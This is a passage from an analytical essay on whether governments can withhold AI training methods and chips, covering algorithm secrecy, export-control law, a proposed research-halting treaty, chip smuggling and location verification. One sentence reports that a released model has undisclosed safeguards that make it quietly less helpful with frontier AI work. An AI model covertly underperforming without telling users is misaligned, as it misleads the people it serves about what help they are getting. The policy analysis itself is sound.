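A small academic team built a rival to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within about seven months, even though it knew only the general plan of the system and not its exact architecture or most of the training techniques. The rival, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predictions match real protein structures, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The academics used about half as much compute, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

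Copying methods quickly does little to help a company that is short of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for that gap. A company that learns a rival's method on the day of release still has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival keeps advancing. It usually also has to run experiments to get the method working. This is consistent with MiniMax and Z.ai putting only a small share of their research spending into final training runs.

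Knowledge also flows in both directions. The large laboratories read the papers DeepSeek publishes, and they hire researchers from smaller organisations as well as losing people to them. When both sides learn a method, the tenfold gap therefore stays roughly the same.

It would be hard for a follower with much less compute to catch up through better methods alone. If methods keep tripling in efficiency each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods about two years ahead to match the leader, since $3^{2.1} \approx 10$. Copying the leader cannot put the follower ahead, so the follower would have to make the discoveries itself and keep the leader from learning them.

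Epoch AI acknowledges its evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that lets a smaller company leap ahead. It also thinks distillation narrows the gap more than copying methods does. Its conclusion about methods still seems sound for ordinary improvements. A trailing company that copies them can avoid falling further behind but will not catch up that way.

Shlegeris gauges the speed of diffusion differently. He compares having the private information he would learn by working inside a frontier company with knowing in advance what will become public or circulate as rumour. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to him if he could see 2.5 months ahead. He says that the company employees he has asked tend to give similar answers.

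If that figure applied to methods, the advantage would be small, because 2.5 months of progress at a threefold annual improvement is equivalent to about 26% more effective compute. But the estimate covers all information that could help make AI safer, and Shlegeris considers algorithms and architecture the least important part of it. An engineer trying to build a competing model would value different things. Shlegeris also has friends at the laboratories and hears a lot of gossip, so he already knows more than most outsiders. A researcher in another country might gain much more from the same access.

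His other reason to think the secrets are modest is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But he notes that many open-weight developers probably trained on the outputs of stronger models, so their methods may be further behind than their models' scores suggest.

### What it takes to protect a method

The policy question is whether developers could keep methods secret for longer if they or a government wanted this. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that protecting methods is difficult but not hopeless. They consulted 20 specialists, mostly in security, about "algorithmic insights", their term for techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems.

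A company can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers, but the methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some methods are complicated systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others take only a few sentences to explain. A short idea can be as valuable as a complicated system, so the most important ideas may be among the hardest to guard. The specialists thought an idea as important as the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

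Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also explain why such ideas are worth protecting. Someone who learns a new training method can use it in every model they build afterwards, whereas stealing a model's weights gets them only one working model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A company that had obtained this method before publication could have made each of its later models more useful, provided it had enough compute, data and skilled engineers to build them.

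The report sets out five levels of security. Each level includes the measures of those below it and adds to the protection a company already has for its weights.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it requires | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as strong log-ins and monitoring of important devices | Very low |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted devices, staff training, and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Low |
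| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal classification of secrets, separate compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on daily work |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, two-person access to the most sensitive methods, restrictions on travel and publication | Major disruption and long preparation |
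| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | A reorganised company, years of preparation and probably government help |

Many developers may already meet the two lowest levels. The middle level resembles what defence contractors do, so it is demanding but familiar. Delaney and Acharya report that Google has described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2 of RAND's earlier scale for protecting weights. This doesn't directly show how well Google protects its methods, but it suggests that levels 4 and 5 would be a very large step.

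The report does not estimate what any level would cost, and the main drawback of the top level is probably slower research. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, and Level 5 would forbid anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The specialists broadly agreed that strong protection is costly and that only strong protection would stop a determined state. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the disruption.

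Even perfect security would not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently or working it out from a product. A company could prevent the latter by not releasing the product, but it would lose the revenue. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore distinguish an idea's importance from how long it will stay secret. Shielded rooms might be justified for an idea that could stay secret for years, but hardly for one that others will find within weeks. However, a company has to decide how to protect an idea before it knows how long the secret will last.

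The RAND report and Shlegeris's estimate conflict less than they seem to. He estimates the average value of private information under today's fairly loose secrecy, while the report covers what a company could do about a particular method it considers important. Most secrets could be short-lived while a few still matter a great deal, as the work behind o1 did.

Whether the methods are public enough to rule out controlling them therefore depends on the government's goal. If it wants to keep a fixed level of ability away from small groups, they nearly are, because published methods already provide much of that ability and better security cannot make them secret again. If it wants to keep a lead over a rival state, it can still help its laboratories protect what they have not yet published, although the benefit may last only months.

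Methods may also become less public as AI systems take over more of the research. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction with a model it did release, Fable 5. The system card describes safeguards that make the model less helpful with frontier AI development, such as designing training infrastructure, without showing users that they are in effect. Shlegeris expects competition to keep secrets short-lived for now. But if one company pulled well ahead, it would have less reason to release its models, and the gossip outsiders depend on might stop. Two months of private progress could then be worth far more than it is today.

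## Whether published knowledge can still be restricted

The argument's second premise is that nobody can withdraw public knowledge. This is hard to dispute for methods already published, but a government might still prevent the publication of new ones. American officials have tried this with encryption, hydrogen bombs and patents, with mixed results.

### What the export rules leave alone

The US Export Administration Regulations require licences for sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. They also count it as an export when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

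The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the rule, exempts unclassified technology or software from the regulations once somebody has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The exemption also covers unpublished manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers, if they intend the work to become public on acceptance. Qualifying fundamental research can be exempt as well, according to Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*.

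If the Commerce Department added an AI training method to its control list under these rules, an American laboratory would need a licence to explain the method privately to a partner in Beijing, but could post it without one on a public website, where anyone, including the partner, could read it. The rules can help a company keep a method secret, but the government can't use them to stop a company from publishing it.

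The exemption for published information does not cover some encryption software, or files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Both exceptions apply to files that a machine can run, not to explanations of how something works. The Commerce Department could try a similar exception for training code, but it would probably face the free speech objections that encryption researchers raised in the 1990s.

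Governments can also attach conditions to research funding. A question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes the case of a researcher whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. The export rules did not apply to the paper, but publishing it without clearance could bring penalties under other laws. Such conditions give a government some control over research it pays for, but most frontier developers spend their investors' money.

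### Encryption code and free speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition. It also told him he needed a licence for his academic paper about the program, and dropped that claim only after he sued.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They held that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They objected to the licensing scheme because it gave officials unlimited discretion, let them delay indefinitely by referring an application to the President, and denied applicants a hearing in court, but they did not rule out every form of licensing. The dissenting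 judge saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, and therefore considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech.

In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. According to Brausch's (2016) summary of the litigation, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules before they could rehear it, and the case went back to the lower court. The judge there dismissed it in 2003. As *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports, she relied on the government's promises not to enforce several parts of the new rules and never decided whether they were constitutional.

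Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, also won only a partial victory. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but accepted that national security could outweigh that protection. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its restriction would directly reduce it. The court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the loosened export rules.

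AI papers and training code would probably get similar protection. A government that wanted to license their publication would need clear criteria, quick decisions and a route to the courts. It might also struggle to show that the restriction would work, since foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek publish their own methods.

The comparison with encryption is weaker because training code can do less on its own. Anyone with an ordinary computer could compile an encryption program and send secret messages, but someone with a frontier laboratory's training code would still need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model. The government would therefore find it harder to argue that the code is dangerous in itself, and a judge might ask why it did not restrict the chips instead. A rule against publishing would also affect different people, mostly those at universities and smaller developers,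 because the leading American laboratories already withhold their best methods.

### Secrecy by statute

The government has had a stronger legal position on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In March 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The defendants said the article contained only public information. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin disagreed and granted an injunction. He found that some concepts in the article were not public, and noted that recognising and assembling the relevant facts took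 expertise. He accepted that nobody could build the bomb without a large industrial base, but thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

This reasoning fits AI methods fairly well. DeepSeek's published fixes for its unstable training runs are of little use without a data centre, but they could save a rival some failed attempts. The legal grounds for restriction fit less well. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren thought the most important difference between that case and his was that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear information, and it has passed none for AI methods. He also relied on the risk of nuclear annihilation, and a government would find it much harder to prove that one more improvement in training poses a comparable danger.

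The injunction failed anyway when other newspapers published the information. The government gave up, and the article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The case ended before the Supreme Court could decide whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Secrecy orders on patents attract less attention and last longer. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications if disclosure would harm national security. Officials must renew each order every year in peacetime, and an inventor who disobeys risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The government issued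 356 new orders that year, nearly three times the previous year's number. None of them applied to a private inventor, although private inventors received about 15 a year over five years.

Most of the orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who have their own reasons to cooperate. The system also depends on inventors applying for a patent before they disclose their inventions publicly. Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 weakened the system by giving inventors more freedom to disclose first and file later. An AI company that posts a method online or keeps it as a trade secret may never file for a patent.

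### A treaty against new research

These precedents concern particular documents and inventions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose restricting a whole field of research. They think AI much smarter than humans at everything could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely.

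The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of what DeepSeek used in the main training stage of V4-Pro. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. According to the proposal, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

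Compute limits would lose their force if methods kept improving, so the treaty also restricts research that would undermine them. This includes:

- methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits;
- better designs for AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them.

An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited kind. People could still do research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, and use existing models.

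Under the treaty, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, which could include many published ones. In effect, governments would try to freeze methods roughly where they stood when the treaty began, without trying to erase what people already know.

### How anyone would check

Scher and colleagues start from the small number of people involved in frontier AI research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute. Under their proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

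But each inspection would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could presumably block an inspection of its own facilities. The two countries would then have to rely on their intelligence services, which the draft encourages them to use.

A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 measures, some of which prevent violations instead of detecting them. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. For known laboratories, he favours automated code review, which could flag forbidden work without showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Scientists might also have to submit papers for review before publication.

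The greatest difficulty is that some research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers came up with about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need bigger clusters to test them. Inspectors could examine the code running on those clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still make a discovery but could not easily use it on the largest machines.

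Making the research illegal would also discourage people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative.

### Objections to the treaty

A ban on publishing and teaching would clash with the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule, the encryption controls and patent secrecy as precedents, though they acknowledge that it is unresolved whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. These precedents are weaker than they look, because the government abandoned the Progressive case and loosened the encryption rules before there was a final ruling on either. A treaty would not avoid the problem, since American courts hold treaties to the Constitution too. The draft's articles on research set no deadline for decisions and give scientists no right to go to court, although a national law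 could add both.

Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. The treaty proposal replies that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would have far more power than the treaty gives anyone, and that narrow legal powers and transparency would limit abuse. This reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is a real prospect.

The treaty's proposers concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. They hope the damage to other fields will be negligible. That seems optimistic, because the treaty would also stop improvements in AI chip manufacturing, and some of the same processes make chips for smartphones.

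The scope is also vague, because researchers would have to judge whether their work might "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. The proposed solution is a permanent office that would answer questions and redraw the boundary as the field changed, as American nuclear agencies do. But Bernstein asked a similar office about one short program and received confusing letters for years. AI researchers would face a harder question, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Scher leaves the boundary open and admits that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

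Secret state programmes are probably the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. A state could also hide a data centre, which Scher considers the hardest case. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that even an honest government might be unwilling to open its classified programmes to prove it was complying. He thinks it would help that there are few top researchers, because a rival might notice if several disappeared into a secret project. That advantage would shrink once AI systems could do the research themselves.

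### How much of the premise survives

The premise is right about methods that are already public. Barnett rates progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, and even the proposed treaty would leave published knowledge public. But governments need not treat all future methods as public. A government can support companies that want to keep secrets, attach conditions to research it funds and, with a new statute, perhaps block a few exceptionally dangerous publications. None of this would stop DeepSeek from publishing in China, so a government acting alone could at most delay the spread of what its own researchers discover.

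Stopping new methods everywhere would take something like the treaty, and the treaty proposal says that the political will for it does not yet exist. Slowing everyone may still depend on stopping new methods. Barnett argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research, and these would have to be in place before the next important method became public.

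## Compute: withholding chips through export controls

Governments have more experience withholding chips than any other input to frontier AI. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times, sometimes to close a loophole and sometimes because a new president wanted a different policy.

### Why suppliers can withhold chips

Several companies have to work in sequence to make an AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD plans the circuits. A chipmaker, usually TSMC, prints them on silicon with ASML's lithography machines. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which deliver data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. A buyer cut off from one of these companies has few alternatives.

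Other suppliers may also have no chips to sell. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory supplies have all struggled to keep up with demand for AI. A shortage makes a refusal more effective, because the rejected customer cannot simply order from a competitor. The supplier also loses less revenue by refusing, since it can sell the same chips to someone else. Both effects would weaken if production caught up with demand.

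Many of these companies are outside the United States. American officials regulate them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology or equipment, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. The United States still depends on its allies to restrict exports of the most important machines. The Dutch government, for example, has not let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China.

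Supply is much less concentrated once the chips leave the factory. Other companies build them into servers and sell the servers through distributors to data centres around the world, many of which rent out computing time. Officials can monitor a few chipmakers far more easily than thousands of buyers, and both smugglers and renters take advantage of this.

### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

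In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China and also restricted chipmaking equipment. The chip rules covered only products that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it to China legally. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

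A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the loophole by dropping the test of connection speed. The revised rules measure chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Operations on longer numbers take more work, so multiplying by the length puts different kinds of arithmetic on a common scale. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

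$$\text{TPP} = 990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

Data-centre chips with 4,800 TPP or more, including the H800 as well as the H100, now needed a licence, as did some weaker chips. The rest of the China-wide licensing regime stayed as strict as before, according to the National Law Review (2023). In December 2024, BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

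The most ambitious version of the controls never came into full effect. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing rules for chips, and also covered the weights of some advanced models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies spent the time in between unsure which parts were still valid.

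President Trump also relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed its licensing policy to match. The change covers chips with less than 21,000 TPP and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials previously presumed they would refuse such sales. They now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including a third-party review of the chips before export.

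The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 and has faster memory, so China became eligible to buy chips whose TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit. A government that only wants to keep a lead could defend this, because the new cap still excludes Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. But each H200 adds to the compute available to Chinese developers, so the size of the American lead depends on how many licences officials grant.

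### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore train its models on Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre, as long as the chips stayed there.

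BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting or re-exporting advanced AI chips, or transferring them within a country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

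Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H100 turns it into a number of chips:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them would reach the limit.

If developers get 30% of a chip's peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would need about 70 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. They could complete the main training stage of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about 16 months and a run the size of R1's in about seven months. The threshold therefore rules out unlicensed frontier training at any one site, but it still allows training smaller models and running existing ones.

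Operators could avoid such a limit by spreading the work over several sites, so the rule applies the limit to the combined compute of "linked" data centres. Sites are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that provides 500 H100s to Chinese customers in each of two linked buildings would need a licence, although neither building exceeds the limit by itself.

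The rule would be harder to apply to a Chinese laboratory that rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated companies and coordinates the 14,000 chips itself, which Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method might make practical. BIS might treat the 20 sites as linked, but their owners would not be running them as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to add up sites among the key issues for companies to raise with BIS. A Chinese-founded company might also escape the rule by moving its headquarters and its parent company to Singapore.

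The rule works by controlling the supply of chips to the rental business. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has bought its chips, the change of use can require a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters only to operators that want more American chips, but those hoping to keep up with their competitors will need new chips every few years. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and operators may dispute them.

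The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same country does not need. BIS gave some shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period and is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

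Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If operators report honestly, BIS will learn who rents large amounts of compute abroad and could use that information even when it has no reason to refuse a licence.

It is unclear how long the rule will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this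 one withdrew the Diffusion Rule. Congress could make the change more durable, and the House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) calls it indisputable that people are diverting AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries, but says that the exact volume is unknown. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

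That median is about twice the number of H100s needed to complete a run like Grok 4's in nine months. But smuggled chips probably reach many buyers, who would have trouble assembling them into one cluster without attracting attention. The chips are more useful for experiments, smaller models and inference. The width of the range is also a problem, because a government cannot tell whether enforcement is improving if it does not know within a factor of ten how many chips are getting through.

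*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) used the buyers' own records to report that universities on a US blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

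The committee had called him to testify largely because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, one of its executives at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. These facts come from a joint statement by the two departments, which The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) summarises.

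Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Stanciuc (2026) puts the total at $787 million in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Assuming a price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 16,000 chips. This rough figure suggests that one intermediary can handle enough compute to matter to a large laboratory.

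The imports cast doubt on how much a supplier can achieve by refusing to sell. If Megaspeed bought the chips from resellers, Nvidia's list would only have made the company switch suppliers. The imports do not prove that Megaspeed sent any chips to China, which the company denies. Chips that stayed in Southeast Asia could have served Chinese customers over the internet, which was legal at the time.

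Export controls can limit a country's access to advanced chips, but their effect depends on where regulators set the technical thresholds. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China, which had lower interconnect bandwidth and fell outside the rules. The United States revised the thresholds in October 2023 to cover those chips as well.

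Jensen Huang denied giving her confidential information. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and conceded that no company could stop smuggling on its own. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling more chips, so its own checks were an uncertain safeguard. The government's record is not much better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. More than two years after the investigation began, officials still have not said publicly whether the company broke the law.

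Senators also see smuggling and renting as parts of one problem. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The two call for different remedies, however, because an inspector who checks for missing chips can catch smuggling but not renting, which leaves the chip where its owner said it would be.

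### Checking where the chips are

Location verification checks whether a chip is still in the country its seller exported it to. According to CSET, the most promising version uses pings, short messages that require an immediate reply.

The chip holds a secret digital key. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its key, which proves that the reply comes from that particular chip, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of $t$ seconds puts an upper limit on the distance $d$ in kilometres:

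$$d \leq \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal, so the chip can never seem closer than it is. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the location.

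A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because network congestion also causes delays. Regulators would have to send inspectors to investigate slow or missing replies, so CSET recommends combining pings with physical inspections. Inspections alone become expensive as the number of chips grows, while a ping system can check many more chips at little extra cost. CSET judged both methods more feasible than the alternatives, which included video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips.

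CSET is lukewarm about a ping system overall. It thinks the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Some weaknesses follow from the design. A chip that its owner keeps off the internet never replies. Anyone who extracted the key could use a computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. The system also does nothing about remote access, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia that passes every check.

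Responsibility for the checks also matters. A chip may change hands several times, and if each owner reports only on its own purchases, nobody may notice a chip that goes missing between owners. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would also have a certified third party run the servers, so that companies would not be checking on their own customers. Companies would first test different methods, and BIS could later require whichever worked best.

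Nvidia has already deployed its own anti-smuggling technology, Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. CSET's report still treated such a requirement as one policymakers might or might not pursue. By late November 2026, members of Congress were coordinating three proposals to restrict chip exports, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026). On 3 December, lawmakers were still considering whether to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill. They were looking for Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

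### How much compute China is missing

The best measure of the controls is how much compute Chinese developers have despite the leaks. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones do less work per unit of electricity.

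Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times the capacity. If both sites trained a model for equally long with equally good methods, the American model would score about 17 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the relationship Cunningham and colleagues found. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Yet DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is only months behind its American rivals. The gap is this small partly because Chinese companies have compute beyond the Horinger site, including Nvidia chips they have imported, smuggled and rented. Chinese developers may also save compute by copying methods and training on the outputs of American models. The small gap does not show that the chip controls failed, because it might have been even smaller without them.

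The controls do not explain the whole difference in compute either. American companies have more money to spend on data centres and would probably own more chips even under free trade. American chips also reached China legally for much of the period, first H800s and later H200s. Nobody can observe how much Huawei or its customers would have built without the controls.

More direct evidence comes from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that uses Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely. This is a forecast, and Moonshot may yet find other chips or obtain a licence. But it suggests that a leading Chinese laboratory does not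 expect Huawei to supply adequate replacements soon, and that the old rental loophole was very valuable. The earlier controls therefore probably hindered Chinese developers less than officials had hoped.

Huawei is further along with inference than with training. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Inference is easier to start with because it does not require thousands of chips to stay synchronised for months.

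Running inference on Huawei chips still helps with training, because every Nvidia chip that DeepSeek no longer needs for answering users becomes available for experiments and training runs. A laboratory that spends 40% of its compute on inference, roughly Anthropic's share in 2025, would have two-thirds more for research if it could move all of its inference to Huawei chips. The gain would be smaller in practice, since Huawei does not make enough chips for every Chinese company to do this at once.

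### Whether the controls help Huawei

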